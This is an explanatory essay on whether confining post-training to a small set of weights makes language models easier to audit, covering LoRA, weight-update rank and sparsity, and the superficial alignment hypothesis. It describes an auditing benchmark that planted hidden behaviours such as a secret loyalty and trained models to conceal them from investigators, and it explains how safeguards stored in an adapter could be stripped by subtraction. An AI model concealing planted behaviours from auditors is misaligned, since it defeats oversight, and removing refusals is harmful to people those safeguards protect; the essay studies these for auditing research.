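# Does confining post-training to a small part of a model's weights make the model easier to audit?

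## The proposal to freeze most weights during post-training

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, and its output depends on a vast set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests. Post-training covers supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate example answers; preference training, where it learns from judgements about which of two answers is better; and reinforcement learning, where a scoring system rewards the model's good attempts. The base model for a given stage of training is the model before that stage begins.

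Post-training can normally change any weight, so an auditor who wants to know what it taught the model, and whether any of that is unwelcome, has to consider the whole network. Some researchers have suggested freezing most of the weights beforehand. Whatever the model then learned would have to be stored in the small part left unfrozen, and an auditor could concentrate on that part, though it is not obvious that this would make the model easier to audit.

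The proposal appears in a short exchange on LessWrong, a discussion forum that many AI safety researchers use. The exchange began with a remark on another topic by the user dxu, found in *All of dxu's Comments + Replies*, the forum's running collection of dxu's posts. dxu observed that developers had turned from simply scaling up data and computing power towards reinforcement learning on reasoning traces, the written-out working that a model produces before its answer. The example at the time was o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI previewed in September 2024. In dxu's view, the change "basically obviates" safety arguments that rely on imitation as a source of good behaviour, because training now also pushes the model towards correct answers, however it reaches them.

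Mark Xu thought this too strong. Xu argued that a model that starts from human-legible ways of thinking and then undergoes reinforcement learning should turn out very different from one shaped by reinforcement learning from scratch, because training is somewhat more likely to combine legible strategies that are already there. Bogdan Ionut Cirstea disagreed with dxu for a different reason, saying the answer depended on how efficiently large-scale reinforcement learning changes a model's internals, rather than "wrapping it around" them and making the model more reliable. Cirstea added that post-training had in the past been "really bad" at changing the internals.

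A reply to Cirstea suggested that if post-training barely changes a model's internal weights, freezing them beforehand might reduce performance only slightly and "could ease interpretability a lot", interpretability being the study of what a network's internal computations do. Researchers would have less reason to worry about the parts of the network that post-training had not changed. The next comment agreed and turned to the base model. On one popular view, a pretrained model is a simulator that can play many characters, some of them malign. As long as researchers can get the model to play a malign character, they can study that character with interpretability tools. This should also help them build probes, which are small classifiers that monitor a model's internal activity for signs of trouble.

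The proposal is tentative, worded as an "if" followed by a "perhaps". The comments also leave open which weights count as internals and how many a developer could practically freeze. Making the idea precise enough to test takes a little linear algebra.

### Weight differences and rank

Most of a model's weights sit in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The model represents each word or word fragment as a list of numbers, a vector x. A layer of the network multiplies x by a matrix W to get a new vector Wx, and later steps work on the result. Training changes the entries of W. If W' is the trained matrix, then the weight difference is

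ΔW = W' − W

and, because matrix multiplication distributes over addition,

W'x = Wx + ΔWx.

For any input vector, the trained matrix gives the old output plus a correction that depends only on ΔW and the input, so ΔW looks like a natural thing to audit.

When developers fine-tune without restrictions, the change in weights, ΔW, is nonzero nearly everywhere. *Finetuning and Adaptation* (2026), a set of course notes, describes full fine-tuning as modifying every kind of layer, from the embeddings that turn words into vectors to the output heads that turn vectors back into words. The notes warn of catastrophic forgetting, the loss of what the model learned in pretraining, and list four ways to limit it: controlling how far each training step moves the weights, stopping early, mixing in other data, and restricting which weights may change. Only the last is confinement, a rule fixed before training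 that only a small, chosen set of parameters may change. A short training run with small steps may well leave most weights close to where they started, but an auditor would not know in advance where to look.

One way to keep ΔW simple is to limit its rank, the number of independent directions it contains. A rank-1 matrix is a column vector times a row vector. For example, the column (1, 2, 3) times the row (4, 5, 6) gives a matrix with the rows (4, 5, 6), (8, 10, 12) and (12, 15, 18). All nine entries are nonzero, but every row is a multiple of (4, 5, 6), and the six numbers in the two vectors determine the whole matrix.

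Rank-1 updates also have a simple mechanical description. If ΔW = baᵀ, where b is the column and aᵀ the row, then

ΔWx = b(aᵀx).

The number aᵀx measures how strongly the input points along a. The update multiplies b by that number and adds the result to the layer's output, so a works as a kind of detector and b as the response. If an auditor could work out what sort of text increases aᵀx, and what adding b does to the rest of the network, they would have explained the whole update to that matrix.

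Any matrix breaks down into pieces of this form. The singular value decomposition, or SVD, writes a matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces in order of size:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each u and each v is a column vector of length 1, and the singular values σ₁, σ₂, … are positive and ordered from largest to smallest. The u's are at right angles to one another, as are the v's. The number of pieces equals the rank. Stopping the sum after k pieces gives the closest possible matrix of rank k, as measured by the sum of the squared differences between entries. The small example above has one piece, with a singular value of √14 × √77, or about 32.8.

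An auditor who has both W and W' can compute the SVD of ΔW even if the developer let every weight change. Limiting the rank of ΔW also guarantees that the SVD will have few nonzero components.

### LoRA and other kinds of confinement

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, builds that promise into training. Researchers at Microsoft introduced it in 2021 to make fine-tuning cheaper. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, an article from September 2025, describes it as the leading method for adjusting a large network through a much smaller set of parameters. It replaces each chosen matrix W with

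W' = W + (α/r)BA.

Here B has as many rows as W but only r columns, and A has r rows and as many columns as W, so BA cannot have a rank above r. The developer chooses the rank r before training, along with α, a constant that sets the scale of the change. A and B together form an adapter, a small set of added parameters that a developer trains while the base model stays frozen. Developers usually start B at zero, which makes BA zero, so training begins from the unchanged base model.

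A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16,777,216 weights. At rank 1, B is one column of 4,096 numbers and A is one row of 4,096, so training adjusts 8,192 numbers instead of 16,777,216. Each additional rank adds another 8,192.

| Rank r | Numbers trained | Share of the 16,777,216 weights |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 8,192 | 0.05% |
| 16 | 131,072 | 0.78% |
| 64 | 524,288 | 3.1% |
| 2,048 | 16,777,216 | 100% |

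At rank 2,048, half the maximum, the adapter has as many numbers as the matrix, so it saves nothing. Models of about seven billion weights commonly have 32 layers, each with four square attention matrices of this size. (Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between words.) Rank-16 adapters on all 128 of those matrices have 16,777,216 trained numbers in total, as many as one of the matrices. Even at rank 1, the total is a little over a million, which is tiny next to seven billion but still a lot for a person to look through.

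Under LoRA, W is frozen only in the sense that its stored copy does not change. The model computes with W', and BA can alter every entry of W'. After training, the developer may also merge the adapter by adding (α/r)BA to W and ship a single matrix that looks like any other. The LessWrong reply's description of pinning the internals seems closer to a different scheme, in which whole layers keep their matrices unchanged and only certain other layers may change.

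Besides using LoRA, a developer can confine post-training by freezing whole layers. Another option is to train only the biases, the constants that many networks add after multiplying by a matrix. A matrix with 4,096 rows would have 4,096 biases. The developer can also choose individual weights to train and freeze all the others. Choosing 1% of the entries in the 4,096 × 4,096 matrix leaves about 168,000 trainable weights. This produces a sparse update, one that changes only a small fraction of the individual weights, but ΔW need not have low rank.

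### What an audit has to do

"Audit" can also mean more than one thing. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) defines alignment auditing as investigating AI systems for hidden or unintended behaviours. That is the main sense of the word in this field, but the case for confinement depends on three separate tasks, and one can succeed at one of them while making no progress on the others.

One auditing task is to check that nothing outside the permitted part changed. If a developer says that certain layers stayed frozen, an auditor can compare them with the base model number by number. If the developer says that training used rank-16 adapters, the auditor can subtract each base matrix from its trained counterpart and check whether the difference, ΔW, has more than sixteen sizeable singular values. (After the adapters are merged into the model, there will usually be many tiny ones too,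 because stored weights are rounded.) These checks are mechanical and don't require a theory of how the model works, but they do require a trustworthy copy of the base model, which an outside auditor may not have.

Explaining what the change does is a scientific task. The auditor wants to know which inputs activate the update, what it adds to the model's internal activity, and how that addition affects the text the model writes. An auditor might confirm that an update has rank 1 and still have no idea what it is for.

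The remaining job is to find hidden behaviour. Unlike in explanation, the auditor does not know what to look for, or whether there is anything to find. Sheshadri and colleagues built a test of this job. To score auditing methods, they used rank-64 LoRA adapters to plant one of 14 behaviours in each of 56 models, including a secret geopolitical loyalty and opposition to AI regulation. They then trained the models not to confess when an investigator asks. The investigator, an AI agent, had to identify the behaviour from conversations with the model and whatever other tools they supplied. These included tools for examining the network's internals and others that only vary the prompts, so an auditor can succeed at this job without explaining any weights.

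### The argument for confinement and the objection to it

With these distinctions in hand, the LessWrong suggestion can grow into an argument with four premises:

1. Post-training can do its work by changing few parameters.
2. What stayed frozen need not be examined again.
3. The part that changed can be read.
4. Reading it reveals what an audit looks for.

If all four hold, an auditor who has studied the base model once can audit a confined model by reading a small set of parameters. Confinement should be compared with unrestricted post-training of the same base model, with the auditor having the weights from before and after post-training in both cases. Without confinement, the auditor can already subtract one set of weights from the other and run an SVD on the result. Confinement has to make auditing easier than that, without reducing performance more than developers will accept.

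The claim about few parameters rests partly on a comparison of quantities of information. Thinking Machines Lab points out that leading models have upwards of a trillion parameters and learn from tens of trillions of tokens (word fragments), while post-training uses far smaller datasets and usually covers a narrower range of knowledge and behaviour. It seems wasteful to use a terabit of weights to record what a model learned from a gigabit or a megabit of training data, which is a thousand to a million times less. According to the lab, this intuition motivated methods like LoRA. It is consistent with the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that a model gets nearly all its knowledge from pretraining and that post-training mostly teaches it a style of answering.

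Cirstea said that unrestricted post-training had not changed the internals very much. The premise is the slightly different claim that post-training could work with few changes if a developer imposed that limit. Either claim could be true without the other. Unrestricted training might shift billions of weights a little, even though a small adapter would have worked just as well. It might also shift only a few weights, but ones that nobody could have identified beforehand.

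The premise that frozen weights need not be examined again holds only if somebody has already examined the base model and the findings about the frozen part stay true once the trained part is running alongside it. A single study of the base could then serve for every model built on it, which would be very useful to a developer who trains many assistants from one base model or keeps a separate adapter for each customer. The premise does not require the base model to be harmless, and the commenter who brought up malign characters plainly did not assume that it was.

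Reading an update here means turning its numbers into a statement about inputs and effects. Nobody could do this entry by entry, even for the 8,192 numbers of a single rank-1 adapter. An auditor needs to connect a whole direction, such as a or b in the formula above, with something recognisable in text. Having few directions helps only if each one, or a handful together, has a meaning.

The last premise is that the auditor can infer the model's behaviour from the mechanism. An auditor might establish that an update responds to the names of countries and makes certain flattering phrases more likely, but someone would still have to infer from this that the model is secretly loyal to one government. The auditor would also want some assurance that the update contains nothing else of the kind. If the model behaves well almost all of the time, this may be harder to establish than the loyalty itself.

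Against all this stands an objection about misuse. Post-training is also where developers put many of a model's safeguards, trained behaviours such as refusing to help with a weapon. If confinement gathers those safeguards into a small and well-marked part of the weights, it shows the auditor where they are, and it shows the same thing to anyone who wants to be rid of them. With a LoRA adapter in a separate file, that person could simply leave the file out. If the developer had merged the adapter, then someone with a copy of it could undo the merge by subtraction:

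W = W' − (α/r)BA.

This would also remove the useful parts of post-training, but an attacker who could read the update as well as the auditor can might remove the refusals and keep the rest. The same premises that support the proposal therefore strengthen the objection. It matters most for models whose weights are public or might be stolen, since someone who can only chat with a model can't edit its weights.

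## Different senses in which a weight update can be small

The argument for confinement and the objection to it both assume that post-training can fit into a small part of the weights. There are at least five ways to measure how small an update is, and an update that is small by one measure is often not small by another.

The most obvious measure is the number of weights that changed. Rank counts directions instead of entries. An auditor can also count how many layers contain any change at all, or measure magnitude, meaning how far the weights moved. The usual yardstick for magnitude is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which also equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values:

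‖ΔW‖ = √(Σ ΔWᵢⱼ²) = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …).

The fifth measure is length in bits, which is the size of the smallest file that someone with the base model would need to rebuild the trained one. No general procedure can find this file, so researchers compress the update as well as they can and treat the compressed size as an upper limit.

### Five updates to one matrix

A single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix shows most of the disagreement between these senses of "small". In the table, c is the typical (root-mean-square) distance a changed weight moves, and the lengths assume 16 bits per stored number.

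| Update | Weights changed | Rank | Magnitude | Length |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One weight | 1 | 1 | c | 40 bits |
| The diagonal | 4,096 (0.024%) | 4,096 | 64c | 8 kilobytes |
| A column times a row | 16,777,216 (100%) | 1 | 4,096c | 16 kilobytes |
| A random 1% of the weights | 167,772 (1%) | almost certainly 4,096 | 410c | about 0.5 megabytes |
| Every weight independently | 16,777,216 (100%) | almost certainly 4,096 | 4,096c | about 34 megabytes |

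Changing the diagonal alters one weight in every 4,096. Each of those weights is the only one changed in its row and column, so no row of ΔW is a combination of the others, and ΔW has full rank. The update formed by multiplying a column by a row has rank 1 but changes every weight, provided neither vector contains a zero. The lengths of the two updates are within a factor of two of each other.

The length of an update's description also depends on how regular the update is, which the other measures don't capture. If every diagonal entry changes by the same amount, one number and a short rule describe the whole update, even though it has full rank. Describing the single changed weight takes 24 bits for its position, enough to distinguish 16,777,216 positions, and 16 bits for its new value.

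All five updates change just one layer. Retraining a single layer of a seven-billion-weight model might change about 200 million weights, whereas an update that changed one weight in every layer of a 32-layer model would change only 32.

The size of a weight update is a poor guide to how much it changes a model's behaviour. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for what predicts how much a model forgets during fine-tuning. In a small image-classification experiment, three measures of weight change each explained between 34% and 58% of the variation in forgetting, while the shift in the model's output probabilities on the new task explained 96%.

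### What unrestricted post-training changes

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of ten publicly released models before and after reinforcement learning. It covered seven algorithms, including preference-training methods such as DPO (direct preference optimisation), which it counted as reinforcement learning. Training was free to change every weight but changed only about 5–30% of them. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% of the weights were unchanged after about 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning straight after pretraining.

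The changed weights were spread across the model. Nearly every matrix had a similar share of them, apart from the small set of layer-normalisation parameters, which rescale a layer's activity and hardly changed. The updates also had nearly full rank, averaging between 99.2% and 99.8% of the maximum in the four models that Mukherjee and colleagues checked. These updates therefore look much more like the random 1% in the table than like a LoRA adapter.

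Supervised fine-tuning changed far more of the weights, leaving only 6–15% the same. But the algorithm may matter less than the source of the training text. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91% of its weights unchanged, while DPO on text unlike what the model would have written left fewer than 8% unchanged. A model presumably needs less adjustment to learn from text to which it already assigns high probability. Penalizing changes in the model's output and capping the size of each training signal, two common ways to keep a model close to its starting point, had little effect on how many weights changed.

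The estimate that 5–30% of weights change depends on what counts as unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by 0.00001 or less. With a tolerance a thousand times stricter, the unchanged share fell from 81% to 52% in one maths model and from 96% to 72% in another, though it barely changed in several others. One checkpoint in their appendix had 47% of its weights changed even under the looser tolerance.

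A fixed tolerance is awkward because these models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the number. Near a weight w, the gap is roughly |w|/128. For weights smaller than about 0.002 in magnitude, the gap is less than the tolerance of 0.00001, so a weight can move to the next available value and still count as unchanged.

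*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the fixed tolerance with a test equivalent to checking whether the stored value is exactly the same. On its set of models, reinforcement learning left between 36% and 92% of weights unchanged, and supervised fine-tuning between 0.6% and 18.8%. Reinforcement learning still changed fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning, but it changed 8–64% of them rather than 5–30%. The two densest reinforcement learning updates came from versions of ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model known for its long training run of more than 3,000 steps.

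### Whether rounding explains the sparsity

Storing weights in bfloat16 may also cause much of the sparsity. If a weight w moves by less than half the gap to the next representable value, or about |w|/256, the change is lost to rounding. Near 0.02, representable values are 0.000122 apart, so a weight must move by 0.000061 for its stored value to change. At a learning rate typical of reinforcement learning, one training step moves a weight by something like 0.000003, so changing the stored value would take about 20 steps in the same direction.

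Training software usually keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, where these tiny changes can add up, and rounds it to bfloat16 when the model runs. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the two copies while training a 30-billion-parameter model. In each step, more than 99% of the weights changed in the 32-bit copy, but only about 0.6% changed in the bfloat16 copy. The share was 2.4% in a 16-bit format with finer gaps between values, and 0.07% in a coarse 8-bit format. All of these figures come from the same kind of training, so the apparent sparsity depends heavily on the format.

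Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, similarly found that about 99% of weights receive a nonzero training signal at each step, but about 99% of the bfloat16 values do not change. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) reports that 0.4–0.5% of values change per step in a smaller model, and estimates that a steadily drifting weight takes 50 to 200 steps to reach its next bfloat16 value. Different weights change at different steps, so the total share changed over a whole run is much higher than these per-step figures.

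The most direct test is to remove the rounding. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training entirely in 32-bit numbers, the models performed identically, but the weight updates were not sparse at all.

Zhu and colleagues accept part of this account. When they raised the learning rate so that more changes would survive rounding, the sparsity largely disappeared. But they argue that the pretrained model's structure steers reinforcement learning towards certain weights, and that rounding only makes this pattern visible. They compared five models trained from the same base with different data and algorithms. In a middle layer, the sets of changed weights overlapped by about 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with roughly 0.43 expected by chance. When they scrambled some layers' weights before training, without changing what the layers computed, the overlap in those layers fell to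 chance level.

This is good evidence that the pattern is not random, though it doesn't fully separate the effects of structure from those of rounding. A smaller update is enough to change the stored value of a small weight, and Zhu and colleagues found that the changes fell disproportionately on small weights. Two runs from the same base would overlap for that reason alone. Some of the scrambling also altered the sizes of individual weights, so it would have changed which updates were lost to rounding.

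Under either explanation, if a released model runs on bfloat16 weights, an auditor can correctly treat any weight whose bfloat16 value didn't change as unchanged in that model. But the sparsity is a weak indicator of how much the model learned, because a finer number format can make the sparsity disappear while performance stays the same.

### Magnitude and length in practice

The small steps in reinforcement learning make rounding effective, and they also keep the total update small. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao et al., 2025) reports an average update norm of 0.01 for the reinforcement learning algorithm DAPO, 0.79 for DPO and 10.75 for supervised fine-tuning. The supervised run used a learning rate ten times higher, which probably explains some of the difference. Even so, DAPO produced large gains in mathematical reasoning with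 an update about a thousand times smaller than the supervised one.

There is less evidence on length. To reduce the data sent between computers during training, Miahi and Belilovsky compressed the changes from one training step of a seven-billion-parameter model into 140 megabytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for the whole model. An auditor can't infer the length of the complete update from this figure. The files for all 400 steps of a typical run in their experiments would add up to 56 gigabytes, four times the size of the model, because many weights change more than once and would be counted each time.

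As a rough calculation, suppose that 20% of seven billion weights change. Recording which ones changed takes about 0.6 gigabytes, and storing their new 16-bit values takes another 2.8. Better compression would shrink this, perhaps a lot, since most of these weights have probably moved by only a few of the gaps between adjacent 16-bit values. But a rank-1 adapter of about a million numbers fits into 2 megabytes before any compression. Measured by storage, a naturally sparse update can be more than a thousand times larger than an adapter that alters every entry of the matrices it is attached to.

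### How many directions an update needs

Exact rank is not much use for measuring real updates, because rounding errors alone can raise it to the maximum. Shenfeld and colleagues found full-rank updates from every algorithm they tried, so exact rank did not distinguish reinforcement learning from supervised fine-tuning.

A more forgiving measure is the smallest number of singular directions, k, that accounts for most of an update's squared magnitude:

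(σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) ≥ 0.9.

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024), which compared adapters with full fine-tuning on code and mathematics, used a threshold of this kind. According to the summary in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri et al., 2026), capturing 90% of the variance in a full update took 10 to 100 times as many directions as a typical adapter has, or 160 to 1,600 per matrix when compared with a rank-16 adapter. This suggests that, at least in supervised training on code and maths, full fine-tuning does not naturally produce low-rank updates that LoRA simply stores in less space.

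Cai and colleagues asked instead how many directions of the update a model needs to keep its performance. After reinforcement learning, they took the SVD of each ΔW and kept only the largest component, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ. They scaled it up to match the original update's magnitude and added it to the base model. On average, the resulting model had about 99% of the fully trained model's reasoning performance. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) starts from this finding and notes that adding further directions makes almost no difference.

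One direction per matrix still adds up to at least 128 directions across the attention matrices of a typical seven-billion-weight model. In the DAPO run, the largest piece also contained only 19% of the update's norm, or less than 4% of its squared norm. That piece's success on reasoning benchmarks shows that the rest of the update was mostly unnecessary for solving those problems. The rest could still matter for behaviour that the benchmarks did not test, including the hidden behaviour an auditor would be looking for.

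Supervised fine-tuning gave a very different result. Keeping one direction per matrix left a model with 2.5% of the trained model's accuracy on a set of maths problems. This probably exaggerates how many directions the training needed, because the largest direction made up a smaller share of the supervised update and had to be enlarged about thirteenfold. The same base model scored above 60% after only a twentieth of its reinforcement learning, so enlarging the direction seems to have damaged abilities the base model already had. But even when Cai and colleagues kept 90% of the directions, which should need very little enlarging, the model reached only 47% of the trained model's accuracy.

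### What LoRA learns instead

If full fine-tuning uses hundreds of directions and LoRA uses sixteen, LoRA must reach its results differently. To find the difference, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, took the SVD of the whole weight matrix before and after training, rather than of ΔW. They then compared each of the ten strongest directions in the trained matrix with every direction in the original, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.

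Shuttleworth and colleagues found that nearly every strong singular direction of a fully fine-tuned matrix had a close match in the pretrained matrix, but some strong directions of a LoRA-trained matrix did not. They call these unmatched directions intruder dimensions, defined as singular directions of the trained matrix whose similarity to every pretrained direction falls below a chosen threshold. Intruder dimensions appeared in versions of LLaMA2-7B trained with adapters of ranks up to at least 256. With a rank-2,048 adapter trained on maths, the matrix had no intruder dimensions and resembled a fully fine-tuned one.

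This is fairly unsurprising given the geometry. A random direction in a 4,096-dimensional space typically has a cosine similarity of about 1/64 to any given pretrained direction. A low-rank adapter can change the weights along only a few directions, so it may make a large change along each one. Once a new direction is stronger than most of the pretrained ones, it appears near the top of the SVD.

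Intruders also contribute to forgetting. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained a model on maths with a rank-256 adapter, then reduced the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its size. This cut the forgetting caused by fine-tuning by a third, while accuracy on the maths task fell by 0.1%. They also trained a smaller model on six tasks in a row, merging each adapter before starting the next. Intruders accumulated, and the model lost its earlier skills faster than a fully fine-tuned one.

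Both of these 2024 papers studied supervised training, and later work limits the conclusions they support. Alderete and colleagues trained a 400-million-parameter model to recognise unsafe prompts. Full fine-tuning beat LoRA by two to three percentage points at conventional learning rates, but the gap closed on one version of the model when they tuned each method's learning rate with the same search. Some of LoRA's reported weakness may therefore come from poor tuning, though equal accuracy does not mean the two methods learned the same thing. In reinforcement learning, Zhu and colleagues found that ordinary LoRA was more stable than PiSSA, a variant that starts its adapter along the pretrained matrix's strongest directions. PiSSA gave no clear gain and often collapsed at higher learning rates.

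Intruder dimensions can help an auditor, because a strong new direction is easier to find than thousands of slight adjustments to old ones. But an auditor who learns what a LoRA adapter does cannot assume that unrestricted training on the same data would have produced the same mechanism.

### Which kinds of smallness could help an auditor

A low-rank update is the most promising for auditing, because its rank limits how many pairs of detector and response an auditor has to interpret. This helps most when the limit is exact. If an update has one dominant direction and a long tail of weak ones, the auditor still has to check the tail. Confining the change to a few layers could also help, since the auditor can confirm that the other layers match the base model and concentrate on the ones that don't.

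Changing only a small number of weights helps an auditor much less. Five per cent of a model with seven billion weights is still 350 million, and in the models that Mukherjee and colleagues studied, the changes were scattered through almost every matrix. A small magnitude doesn't help much either, because an update with a norm of 0.01 can add a lot of reasoning ability. An update's length in bits limits how much new information post-training can have put into the model, so a short update could rule out, say, a large memorised document. But a harmful instruction can be very short, and even a rank-1 update to one matrix, at 16 kilobytes, could hold several pages of text.

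An update that happens to be sparse also differs from one that a developer has confined in advance. Mukherjee and colleagues froze every weight outside the changed set, repeated the training, and got a nearly identical model that performed as well or slightly better. However, they knew which weights to leave free only because they had already done an unrestricted run. When they changed just the random seed, the new run changed about 60% of the weights that the earlier run had changed. That is well above the 37% expected by chance, but far too low for an auditor to predict which weights the next run will change.

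Zhu and colleagues came closer to real confinement by choosing the trainable weights from the pretrained model alone, before any reinforcement learning. Their best rule froze only the weights that were both large and important to the matrix's strongest directions, and training with it closely matched unrestricted training. But the rule left roughly 70% of the parameters free to change, so an auditor would still have to examine most of the model.

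## How much post-training can be done with few parameters

Confining post-training to 70% of a model's parameters would do little to reduce an auditor's work. Confinement is worthwhile only if post-training can succeed by changing a much smaller part of the model. Researchers who expect this to be possible often cite the superficial alignment hypothesis, which covers several claims that need separate evidence.

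### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The superficial alignment hypothesis comes from LIMA, a 2023 paper by Zhou and colleagues, who turned a pretrained model into a capable assistant with supervised training on only 1,000 examples. According to the hypothesis, a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learned almost entirely during pre-training", and alignment (roughly, post-training) teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users" (quoted in Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*).

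Vergara-Browne and colleagues find three kinds of support for the hypothesis in earlier work. Some papers, such as LIMA, point to how few examples a model needs. Others point to how few parameters need training, since LoRA often works well while training less than 1% of them. A third group leaves the weights unchanged and relies on prompts. One such method, URIAL, gets a pretrained model to follow instructions by putting an explanation of the task and a few worked examples before the user's question.

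Only the evidence about parameters bears directly on confinement. Training on a thousand examples can still change every weight in the model unless the developer freezes some of them. If a good prompt brings out an ability, the model already had it, but a small change to the weights might not bring it out as reliably.

The hypothesis is also vague about what counts as knowledge or a capability. Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and Lambert (2025) took it to mean that a little fine-tuning should bring a model close to its best performance. They found that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more post-training, and concluded that the hypothesis is incomplete.

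*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) frames the dispute more usefully, by distinguishing post-training that makes a model more likely to do things it could already do from post-training that extends what it can do. Reinforcement learning and training on demonstrations can each have either effect. Good enough demonstrations may teach a model something it would never have produced by itself, while reinforcement learning that keeps the model close to its starting point may only amplify existing abilities.

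### Measuring the hypothesis by program length

Vergara-Browne and colleagues replace the vague terms with a quantity they call task complexity. A task T consists of a set of inputs, the probability of each input, and a rule for scoring answers. Its complexity at performance level δ is the length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least δ:

C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }.

A program that can also read a model's weights, θ, may be far shorter:

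C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P with access to θ) ≥ δ }.

A task's complexity without the model, minus its complexity with the model, is the amount of information the model holds about the task. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis claims that many useful tasks are complex without a pretrained model and simple with one. "Simple" has no natural cut-off, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues study how performance rises with program length.

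Any working program gives an upper limit on this length, much as a compressed file does for a weight update. The team wrote three types of Python script, one for each kind of support. The first contains a compressed prompt, the second contains compressed training examples and fine-tunes the model on them when it runs, and the third contains an adapter's weights. The length does not include standard software libraries or the work of finding the program.

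The three open models tested had 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. For translation from English to French, 3,992 bits raised the 7-billion-parameter model from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The models needed a little over 10 million bits, about 1.25 megabytes, to reach their best scores on an instruction-following test.

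These amounts of information are small, but only the longest successful programs contained adapters. The shortest were prompts, and those of medium length contained training examples. Training on a few kilobytes of examples can change every weight in the model, so evidence that a task needs little information supports confinement less than it first appears to.

The last few points of performance could also require a much longer program. The 3-billion-parameter model, SmolLM3, reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model. Olmo3-32B reached 78.4% with 151 kilobytes, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. Vergara-Browne and colleagues accept that further gains might take considerably more information, and so concede part of what Raghavendra and Lambert had argued.

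They then repeated the measurements on versions of the models that had already been post-trained. SmolLM3's best maths score rose from 58.4% to 82.8%, and programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. Its post-training data had included GSM8K's training examples, which could explain part of the change. Experiments on small adapters still need to be interpreted with caution if the model has already been post-trained, because a very small update may be enough to complete the training.

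### Training only the output layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of alignment is superficial by confining it to one place. They froze all of Llama 2, a model from Meta, except its output layer, the last matrix, which gives every possible next token a score. They then trained this layer to reproduce the probabilities of Llama 2-Chat, Meta's post-trained version. If h is the vector that the frozen layers produce, the new scores are

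(W + ΔW)h.

The update can change how the model turns h into words, but not how the earlier layers process the text. Chen and colleagues call anything the model can learn this way "superficial knowledge".

The model with only its output layer retrained did as well as the full chat model on tests of toxic and harmful answers. In maths, retraining the output layer raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 3.7% to 14.0%, compared with 23.0% for the chat model. Averaged over two model sizes, it recovered 58% of the chat model's gain in maths and 78% of its gain on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy.

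In one example, the models were asked for the total cost of some pastries. The pretrained model just added up the three prices per dozen. With the new output layer, it began with "To find the total cost", multiplied each price by the number of dozens, and set out the sum correctly, but then added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894 instead of 694. The chat model got the correct total. Chen and colleagues conclude that the output layer can supply a methodical style but not the deeper processing that calculation requires.

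Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that there is no reason to restrict superficial knowledge to the output layer. When they trained only that layer of Olmo3-7B on GSM8K, the resulting program was longer and less accurate than the alternatives. The choice of layer matters for confinement too. The output layer of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 has about 131 million weights, far more than many adapters, so its failure at arithmetic probably has more to do with its position than its size.

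### TinyLoRA and the 13-parameter result

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, asked how small an update could get. Even at rank 1, LoRA adds about 3 million trained numbers to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Their method, TinyLoRA, avoids this by reusing directions from the pretrained matrix. It takes the SVD of W itself, keeps the r largest pieces, and sets

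W' = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ.

The columns of U and V are the strongest singular directions of W, and Σ contains their singular values. Each P is an r × r matrix of random numbers that stays fixed, and training changes only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ. Morris and colleagues used r = 2 in their main experiments, so each P mixes two directions in a fixed way, and each v controls how much of that mixture to add. Many weight matrices can share the same v's, so the whole model can have as few as one trained number.

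The update has very few trained parameters, but it changes nearly all the entries in the 196 matrices that TinyLoRA adapts in Qwen2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba. The change to each matrix has a rank of at most 2. An auditor with the pretrained weights could still compute beforehand which directions the update can use.

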